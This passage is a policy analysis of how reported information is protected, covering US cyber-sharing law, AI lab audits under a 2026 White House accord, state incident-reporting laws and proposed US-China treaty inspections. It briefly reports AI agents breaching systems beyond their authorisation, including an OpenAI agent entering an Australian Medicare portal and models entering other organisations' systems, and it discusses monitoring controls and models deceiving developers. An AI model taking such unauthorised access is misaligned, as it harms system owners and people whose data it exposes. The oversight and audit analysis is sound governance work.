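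The Act had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown restored the Act's protections on 12 November, but they lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that repeated short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan lawful sharing.

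The lapse was a rough test of whether companies shared data mainly because of the protections. If they did, they should have stopped. Computer Weekly reported that the lapse appeared to have had a limited effect on actual sharing. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

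This is a poor experiment, though. The first gap lasted only six weeks, and companies had reason to expect a renewal because the law had support from both parties. One Senate bill would have extended the protections retroactively to cover the gap. Companies with contracts and software already in place would also have had to make an effort to stop sharing data. Daniel's comment about newcomers is perhaps more useful, because a company that has never shared data has to decide whether to accept the risk of starting.

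Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group that shares threat data among health organisations, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had been worried when the law expired. In the magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, he called the extension "a good sign" of support for the law.

As of early December 2026, a stopgap funding bill keeps the Act in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber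 threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their lobbying suggests that they value the protections, even if a short lapse did not stop them from sharing.

An AI law that protected disclosures for only a few months at a time would be weaker than the cyber law. A researcher who describes a dangerous experiment today may worry about how a prosecutor will read the description in five years. Before its first lapse, the cyber law at least provided that its protections would continue to cover actions taken and information obtained before it expired.

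### Why pilots report and companies drift away

The two sides of the inequality help explain the difference. A pilot has a great deal to lose from a suspension, and the scheme offers her a way to avoid one by filling in a form that takes little time. She also has reason to trust the promise, because the agency that reads her name cannot punish her and soon sends the name back.

For a company that sends in threat data, the burden of contributing, c, is higher and the benefit, B, is lower. Its staff have to format the data correctly and strip out personal information, and they may lack software that makes this easy. CISA officials reported that vendors' support for the required formats was inconsistent. In return, the company may get a feed of indicators that it can't easily sort, and it can benefit from others' contributions without making its own. Legal protection could reduce the risk, q,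 to zero, but the company would still have no reason to contribute if B were smaller than c.

This comparison can't prove that protection works in one field and not in the other, because the fields differ in other ways. Pilots report single events and have their careers at stake, while companies supply a continuous stream of data and have legal departments. Aviation also has a long tradition of studying accidents, which may have made people willing to report before anyone promised them protection. But the evidence fits the idea that a promise helps most when fear of punishment is the main obstacle and the person who reports gets something in return.

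AI companies and their staff could face both kinds of obstacle. An engineer who disabled a safety monitor by mistake is much like the pilot, and a waiver might persuade him to report it. A lab that could send a regulator a daily summary of attacks on its models is closer to the companies in the cyber scheme. It would be more likely to keep sending the summaries if the regulator warned it about attacks on other labs in time for it to act.

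### Does the promise shelter wrongdoing?

One objection to these schemes is that they let people escape punishment for breaking safety rules. The exceptions partly answer this, since the schemes don't protect drunk pilots, smugglers or anyone who broke a rule on purpose. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still record a violation, which counts against the pilot for the next five years.

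There is little evidence on how often officials use the exceptions. The 2015 cyber law requires the inspectors general to report how many times federal agencies have used shared data to prosecute one of the listed offences, but the Justice Department told them that it did not track this. Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally could not recall shared data ever serving as evidence in a criminal trial. This suggests that companies have had little cause to fear prosecution based on what they share, although shared data could have given investigators leads that they then confirmed from other sources. The FAA's guidance on the NASA system doesn't give the number of crimes and accidents that NASA has referred.

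Anonymity can hide one person's repeated mistakes, and the exceptions do not solve this problem. If a pilot sends NASA ten reports about the same kind of mistake, NASA's files will not show that they came from one person. The five-year condition doesn't help, because it applies to violations the FAA has found, not reports the pilot has filed. An airline committee is more likely to notice, since it deals with the company's own employees and can send one of them for more training. An AI lab's safety team might similarly need to know that a single engineer was behind a series of failures, even if the regulator did not.

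A promise not to punish should also leave officials free to fix the problem. The FAA says it will correct defects that the reports reveal, whatever happens to the people who reported them. The cyber law, however, restricts the use of shared data to regulate lawful activities as well as to punish them. That may do little harm when the data is the address of an attacker's server, but copying the rule unchanged for AI would be a serious mistake. If a lab voluntarily reported that one of its models helped users make a pathogen, and no law yet forbade releasing such a model, the rule could prevent the regulator from using the report to keep the model off the market. An AI law could rule out fines based on the report but allow emergency orders.

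### When an inspector finds it first

The aviation schemes and the cyber law protect information that someone volunteers, but they don't require an inspector to ignore what she finds. The FAA can open a case if it learns of a violation from a source other than a NASA report, and the 2015 Act similarly leaves companies subject to lawful investigations. The inspector at the imagined compute site reads the operator's logs and messages under her own authority, so neither promise would stop her from referring the finance executive's messages.

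The FAA's waiver could still be useful in an inspection, because it applies even when officials discover the violation independently. Suppose an engineer at the site realises that a training run has passed the legal cap because he set the wrong limit. If he reports this within ten days and an inspector finds the run in the logs three months later, the regulator could order the company to stop using the model but not fine the engineer. Without the deadline, he could wait to see whether an inspector was coming before deciding to report. A waiver of this kind would also have to leave in place AI companies' existing legal duties to report, as the aviation scheme does.

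Extending the waiver to the company would be riskier. A pilot has to write her own report, but an AI company could have its models draft thousands, reporting every borderline event to avoid punishment if an inspector later found it. The regulator would then face the same problem as the users of the cyber system, who received millions of indicators and could not tell which ones mattered. The regulator could require a responsible manager to sign each report, and could refuse the waiver if the report left out what the company knew about the cause.

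## Audits of AI companies in 2026: who may learn what the auditor finds

Outsiders who examine AI companies mostly work under private contracts that the companies help write, whereas the FAA and NASA publish the terms on which they read pilots' reports. Six American companies have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, so these contracts will soon govern a good deal of sensitive information.

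### A two-page accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX as a signatory instead of xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

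The accord therefore only outlines the auditor's scope and names one recipient for the findings, the board committee. Mascellino's account of the four layers includes no confidentiality rule for auditors and no duty to report to a regulator, the police or the public. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the two-page accord does have little room for such definitions.

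The White House also did not announce any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

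The auditor may arrive a month before the standards exist, in which case the company will write them. The company can word the mandate too narrowly, and a serious problem could fall outside it. In European competition raids, the danger was instead that the Commission would word its inspection decision too broadly.

The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor assessing controls might read test results and a sample of incident files, while one monitoring model safety could reasonably ask to see whatever the models are doing now, including work for customers, and would come across far more by accident. The change may be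 loose drafting, but a company and its auditor could each cite the version they prefer.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

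The companies worried about trade secrets, especially with embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab and could take what they learn to a rival. One proposal would have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

An observer can deter copying and could later testify that evaluators had strayed outside their mandate. Companies' lawyers shadow officials during dawn raids to gather the same kind of evidence. But the observer also learns which files interest the evaluators, and staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening. The ban on working for two labs at once doesn't stop an evaluator from joining a rival the following year. The ban also hurts safety, because someone who has seen two labs can more easily tell when one is doing something unusual.

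Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can include what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. The unpublished training method at the imagined compute site is an example, since it is both a trade secret and a way around the cap on computation.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not asking for a veto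 over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it made large cuts.

Under OpenAI's approach, as with the logs of withheld documents that the SEC accepted from China in 2014, readers know something is missing but can't judge whether it had to be withheld. Anthropic's distinction has a practical reason, since a new evaluator may not recognise a trade secret, but it also gives the company the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of standing up to it. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

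A contract could settle all these questions about publication and rivals but not whether the evaluator may go to a regulator. An evaluator might be free to make a referral even without the right to publish, or might have promised not to make one despite having full editorial independence.

The accord attaches no legal penalty to refusing an audit, so what a company loses by refusing, R in the condition qL < R, is mostly reputation and political favour. But a company that hires its own auditor can reduce q, the chance of a leak, by choosing someone discreet and negotiating the contract. That should make the company more willing to accept an audit, but it also gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to withhold findings that should be disclosed.

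### A proposal for tiers of secrecy

The most detailed plan for such audits appeared eight months before the accord. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as rigorous verification by a third party of a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine four categories of risk:

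- deliberate misuse of AI, for example in cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal;
- information security, including the theft of a model or of users' data;
- broader social effects, such as addiction to AI.

Auditors would look at the whole company, because danger can arise from a model it never releases or from a bad decision by managers. They could ask for governance records, details of how computing power is allocated, and interviews with staff. With such a wide mandate, they could come across the messages of people like the finance executive.

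Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits, ranked by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't consider the third and fourth feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

To protect secrets, they propose showing different people different amounts.

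| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| A few auditors on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement | Some of the most sensitive material |
| The rest of the audit team | Less sensitive material, and AI-made summaries or analyses of what the company can't share directly |
| Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators | The full report |
| The public | A summary or a redacted report |

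The restrictive agreement combines an access limit and a use limit. It keeps most of the team from seeing the training method and relies on a promise from the few who do. The AI summary works more like a filter team, but without people who could later work for a rival. However, it may leave out an important sentence, and if the company supplies the software, the auditors have to trust the company they are auditing.

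The two devices could support each other. One auditor under the restrictive agreement could compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. If the software dropped something important from 5% of documents, the auditor would find at least one omission in a sample of 60 about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). This check would work for careless summaries, but not well against a company that arranged for the software to drop a single document.

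Brundage and colleagues also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. The EU's rules for model evaluations have no such cooling-off period. Under their proposal, auditors could adjust their scope as issues emerge, and companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

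The proposed safe harbours would legally protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practice. Use immunity, by contrast, protects the person who disclosed the information. Under a safe harbour, an auditor might be protected from a lawsuit over her methods while the company could still be sued over what she found, so the safe harbour would not ease the company's legal concerns about the audit.

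None of the plan's design principles covers evidence of an unrelated offence. Securities fraud fits none of the four risk categories, although an auditor could argue that dishonest managers make the company's safety claims less believable. If she put the fraud in her full report, it would go to directors and executives, who may include the man who wrote the messages.

An audit can also avoid most incidental discoveries by keeping the auditor away from the files. In August 2026 AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini model on prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), hardware checks and agreed redactions of code hid each side's secrets from the other, although parts of the process still relied on Google. Trask, who coined "bundling problem" with his colleagues, led the technical report.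 Such an auditor learns little beyond how the model answers, so she won't find the finance executive's messages, but she also won't find out that staff concealed a dangerous incident.

### The opposite rule for financial auditors

Accountants who audit public companies in the United States have a legal duty to follow up illegal acts they come across. Congress added it to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995 as Section 10A. It covers any violation of law, whether or not the auditor thinks it affects the accounts, and it works by escalation:

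1. If the auditor becomes aware of a possible illegal act, it must determine whether one probably occurred and what effect it could have on the accounts, including fines and damages.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, it must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects this to change its opinion or make it resign, it must report its conclusions to the full board.
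4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what it concludes in that report.

Under this duty, an illegal act reaches the SEC only if it is material to the company's accounts and the company fails to deal with it, so a board that acts promptly can keep the matter private. That would give an AI company an incentive to fix a problem, but a dangerous offence that is financially trivial might never reach a regulator.

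Such a duty might make companies hide things from their auditors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar worry in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The tax authorities wanted papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young had estimated how much extra tax its client, an oil company, might owe. An appeals court had protected the papers, fearing that clients would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" and reasoned that a responsible company would not risk a qualified opinion, in which the auditor publicly expresses reservations about the accounts, just to hide a doubtful tax position.

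The Court had no data to support its prediction about companies' behaviour, but the prediction is believable because public companies need audited accounts to sell shares. An AI company, by contrast, can release a model without an auditor's approval. If its auditor threatens to publish reservations, the company may lose some customers or find another auditor. The argument that AI companies will stay frank even if auditors must report them therefore depends on first giving the audit some legal consequence.

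### Would the duty bind an accountant who audits AI?

Section 10A applies to the financial-statement audits that securities law requires. It would not apply to an accounting firm hired only to check a lab's safety controls, even if the lab's shares trade publicly. It is less clear whether Section 10A applies if the same firm also audits the lab's accounts. The section refers to an auditor who "otherwise becomes aware" of an illegal act during the financial audit, and the firm could hardly claim to be unaware of what its safety team had told it just because its financial audit team did not know.

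Accountants also follow professional codes, which are broader. Since 2017 an international ethics standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations has applied to accountants in audits and other services. It covers data protection and public safety as well as fraud, but not personal misconduct unrelated to the client's business. An accountant who suspects an offence should raise it with management and then consider whether the public interest requires more. The standard lets her tell an authority without breaching her duty of confidentiality, provided the law doesn't forbid it, but doesn't require her to.

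The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted a version of this standard that took effect in 2023. Its members may not report to an outside authority without the client's consent unless the law requires it. An accountant in London and one in New York who find the same evidence at an AI lab could therefore have different options for reporting it.

Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC, an AI insurance and certification company, have already announced a joint service that combines the accountants' usual examination of a company's data controls with technical tests of AI agents. But accountants' professional codes do not bind engineers who are not accountants. Most of the people able to evaluate an advanced model are engineers, so a duty that depended on professional membership would not cover them, and a lab could avoid it by hiring a consulting firm.

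The inspector at the imagined compute site might now be one of these engineers, working for the lab under a strict confidentiality agreement. If she finds the finance executive's messages, no auditing rule requires her to report them, but the lab can't stop her without legal risk. Unlike an OPCW inspector, she may decide for herself whether to report them. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A 2016 federal law also protects people from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected offence.

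That limits what a company can promise its own staff. A strong secrecy clause in the audit contract does not make the finance executive's messages safe, though he may read it and think it does. The clause protects the training method better, because using a clever technique breaks no law and the engineer has nothing to report.

### When other enforcers want the safety files

An enforcer can seek information from an AI company without the auditor coming forward. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people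 at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

When Trump was asked in September who would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the FTC. A company that had planned its disclosures around the agencies he named would have prepared for the wrong ones.

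The FTC would want an auditor's report on failed safeguards, because it could show that a company knew its public claims were untrue. After *Arthur Young*, a company has little chance of keeping an auditor's papers from a federal agency just because they came from an audit. The company might have its lawyers commission the audit, since American law protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Capital One tried this after its customers' data was stolen in 2019. A court ordered the bank to give a security firm's report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. A company that has publicly promised the White House an audit would struggle to present that audit as preparation for a lawsuit.

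The FTC may by statute share documents it has obtained by subpoena with other federal and state law enforcement agencies, if they certify that they will keep the documents confidential and use them only for official law enforcement purposes. This purpose limitation is so broad that it excludes little except personal and commercial use.

Private plaintiffs may also want what an auditor finds. Duball describes a class action over an OpenAI system's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer crime law and argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. An evaluator checking OpenAI's controls would need to read such emails, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want them for the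 same reason.

Information may also reach politicians. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government's AI testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report does not show that anyone passed on a company's secrets, and a White House may have good reasons to ask about a dangerous model. But informal reports make any use limit hard to enforce. A court can compare a written referral with a mandate, as it compared the Commission's briefing with its inspection decision in *Deutsche Bahn*, but a phone call leaves no written record to check.

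The accord itself creates a similar overlap. The director of national intelligence chairs the AI task force that met the companies in December, and its vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. A company that discusses its audit with the task force may wonder which other agencies will learn what it says.

There is no good evidence yet that the FTC's investigation has made AI companies less open. They kept publishing embarrassing incidents during the summer, when the investigation began. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. But the subpoenas became public only in October, and companies may disclose an incident because they expect it to come out anyway. Comparing companies that received demands with those that did not would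 be difficult, because the FTC has sent demands to more than two companies. The most likely effect is that staff would write less down, which a count of published incidents would not show.

### The Medicare portal

The rules for incidental discoveries assume that an inspector can separate the safety finding from the offence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

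Under the accord, companies are supposed to make sure that their models don't hack into systems, so an auditor who found this in OpenAI's logs would be doing her job. She would also have found a possible crime. A rule that let her act on safety findings but not on offences would both allow and forbid her to act on the same log entry.

It is also unclear who would have committed the offence. Under Australia's Criminal Code, gaining access to restricted data without authority is a crime if the person intended to do so and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company was at fault. The code lets them do this partly through evidence of a corporate culture that tolerated the offence, but this approach is untested for the actions of an AI agent. If it worked, the auditor's conclusion that OpenAI's controls were weak would be useful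 to prosecutors even without the log.

None of the earlier models handles this well. NASA's reporting scheme excludes crimes from its protection, so under that rule an AI company would lose protection for the incidents that regulators most need to hear about. The 2015 cyber law lists prosecuting computer crime among its permitted uses. A strict purpose limitation might protect the company, but it would be absurd if it kept Australia from learning that someone had entered its system.

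Warning the victim is best kept separate from punishing the company. Australia needed to know what the agent had reached so that it could close the gap and check whether anyone's records were at risk. A law could require such a warning within days and forbid its use as evidence, while letting prosecutors use logs they obtained independently. Some companies would still hesitate, because prosecutors could learn from a warning where to look. But people whose data an AI system has exposed have a stronger claim to know than the company has to avoid a lawsuit, and a confidentiality clause in an audit contract shouldn't override that claim.

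### What state laws let officials do with a report

The Medicare breach, a minor breach of a foreign health portal, would probably not have to be reported under California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk has materially increased.

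SB 53 limits what the public may see more strictly than what officials may do. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Unlike the 2015 cyber law, SB 53 has no closed list of permitted uses, and it does not bar recipients from using a report to investigate something else.

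New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline for hiring auditors. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let companies redact their published safety plans but given the Attorney General access to a nearly unredacted copy. It also would have counted some failures as incidents before anyone was hurt, if they clearly increased the risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

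| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | A public company's financial auditor, if the company doesn't | SEC | One business day after the company misses its own deadline |
| SB 53 | The AI developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act | The AI developer | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened |
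| White House accord | The external auditor | The company's board committee | None |

Neither state requires the auditor to report anything to the government. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out an evaluator from another firm. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still only a proposal. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

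An auditor can still trigger the states' reporting duties indirectly. If she tells the board committee about a critical incident, the company can no longer claim not to have discovered it, and California's 15-day reporting period begins. A less scrupulous company could narrow its auditor's mandate to avoid finding out, particularly since the maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

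## Proposed AI treaties: open access for inspectors or sealed checks

Auditors hired under the White House accord work for the company they examine, whereas inspectors under a treaty between the United States and China might work for a rival government. The two countries have no such treaty, but researchers have drafted several ways to verify compliance with one. Some would let foreign inspectors read nearly everything in a lab, while others would use a sealed machine to check the records and give inspectors only the result.

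### Inspectors who can read everything

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Eight days later, Choussat and Khoja argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that governments need no new tools.

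Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question staff and examine the hardware, but they could not run or change anything. The plan would use people instead of monitoring technology that a hostile state can't defeat, which sceptics of a deal with China usually say is necessary and may take years to develop.

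Much of this material already exists. AI companies save logs of their experiments and computing jobs, and Choussat and Khoja say most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. A company would mainly have to give the inspectors permission to see these records. Since no team could read them all, inspectors might direct AI agents to search for possible violations, and the inspectors would then review the results.

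Such access would let inspectors check rules that depend on what a computing job is for. An agreement might, for example, forbid AI systems from designing their successors without human control, or allow companies to train existing models further only in approved fields such as medicine. Inspectors could look at the jobs using the most computing power and ask the staff what each job was for.

The inspector at the imagined compute site would routinely see the training method and the finance executive's messages. The whole-lab inspection proposal sets no rule on what she may keep, pass on or act on. It relies instead on the claim that a leak would do little harm.

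### Are the secrets already lost?

Choussat and Khoja argue that states can get AI companies' trade secrets even without inspections. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's chat channels. Even if a company stopped these leaks, a foreign state could bribe or coerce its staff, break into its network or hide spyware in its hardware. Inspectors would therefore tell a rival little that it couldn't find out by itself.

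What matters is how much inspectors add to the risk. Suppose a secret is worth L to its owner, a rival has a chance s of stealing it without inspections, and a chance t of getting it with them. The expected cost of admitting inspectors is

(t − s)L

If t is 95% and s is 90%, the owner loses 5% of the secret's value to inspections. If s is only 40%, the owner loses 55% of it. Choussat and Khoja give good reasons to think that s is high for ideas that hundreds of employees know, but they don't estimate it. It must be lower for a method that three engineers worked out last week. Speed matters too, because a rival gains more from reading a method on the day it is written down than from stealing it a year later.

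If spies could steal a lab's secrets as easily as the argument for the plan implies, each government could already tell whether the other was obeying a slowdown, and neither would need inspectors. A defender of the plan could reply that spies see only part of a lab, and that a government can't publish stolen evidence without exposing its source. Both points are fair, but the first implies that inspectors would learn more than spies do.

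A slowdown would also change how much harm a leak does. While both countries comply with the agreement, neither can use a stolen training method in a large training run. If the agreement collapses, each country can use everything its inspectors have learned in the race that follows.

Companies may resist even if the argument is right. AI companies that wanted control over what their own evaluators published are unlikely to want Chinese officials to have access to their code. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

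The argument from theft covers only trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja do not discuss military or intelligence work running on the same computers. Governments guard classified work far more closely than a company does its chat channels, so s is presumably lower and L may be much higher. Admitting a foreign inspector to the 3,000 classified chips at the imagined site could therefore be very damaging. But if the host government keeps her away from them, she lacks the comprehensive access the plan depends on.

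Inspectors could also learn how to attack a site. Choussat and Khoja say that if one country refused access, the other could still slow it down by sabotaging its chip suppliers or secretly corrupting its training runs. A lab aware of this would worry about an inspector who knew its network and weak points, much as Iran worried about what the IAEA knew about its nuclear plants.

The argument also doesn't cover unrelated offences. A Chinese intelligence agency that stole the finance executive's messages would be unlikely to send them to the American securities regulator, but an American inspector who read them openly might. A Chinese inspector could instead use the messages to coerce employees. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that states can coerce insiders, and someone who reads all of a company's messages will learn who is in debt, who is unhappy and who has committed fraud. The plan therefore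 needs a strict limit on how personal information may be used, which it does not currently include.

Choussat and Khoja support their plan by pointing to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But counting warheads doesn't reveal how they work. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that those treaties limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could tally by counting the silos, submarines and bombers that carried them. Reading a lab's code is closer to reading a warhead's blueprints, which neither country allowed.

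### A treaty that passes on only what is "pertinent"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with more detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would do the daily work.

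A developer planning a run between those two thresholds would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. The developer would supervise this access, log it and guard against copying. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They could not remove data or storage devices, but they would remember what they had read.

The treaty also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have 24 hours to open the site and would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council, whose two members are the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Article X of a version of the treaty on the web requires only a majority, but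 with two members that still means both votes. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its council can stop an inspection but doesn't have to approve it.

Both the country under inspection and the country that requested it would have to approve the inspectors. This would give the host some protection against borrowed intelligence officers like those who helped discredit UNSCOM, but it would also let the host reject the experts most likely to catch it breaking the rules. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should at least prevent arguments about names during the 24 hours. The draft doesn't limit how many people a country may refuse.

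Under the draft treaty, challenge inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on to the Council "only what information is pertinent to the Agreement". This is a use limit, and a very short one. The draft does not settle:

- who decides what is pertinent, or whether the host can object;
- whether inspectors must destroy, return or may keep everything else;
- whether they may tell anyone other than the Council, such as the police or their own government;
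- what they should do about an emergency that the treaty doesn't cover;
- what happens to an inspector who breaks the rule.

The OPCW has written rules on most of these points. At the imagined compute site, the fraud messages are not pertinent unless they show that the executive also lied about training runs, so inspectors should not otherwise report them to the Council. But the clause by itself would not stop an inspector from reporting them to prosecutors.

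The training method gets even less protection. The treaty restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build advanced general-purpose AI. A method that halves the computation might well fall under that restriction, which would make it pertinent. Inspectors could report a restricted method to the Council without explaining how it works, but the Council might need the details to judge whether they were right. The company's most valuable secret could then reach its main rival through authorized reporting.

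Any filtering would also have to happen before the inspectors report, because the draft treaty requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including inspection results. Each country's own checking would build on its intelligence agencies. The commentary on the draft suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing, under which a recipient needs the original source's permission to pass information on. That rule would protect secrets better, but it would conflict with the technical body's duty to share everything with both countries.

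The draft is firmer on classified workloads. Sensitive sites may use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If those checks can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. To keep its secret, the host of the 3,000 classified chips would therefore have to accept a workable check or stop using the chips. Losing the use of the chips is a clearer penalty than a vote on whether the host has cooperated enough. According to the commentary, however, countries might find it unfair to treat sites differently.

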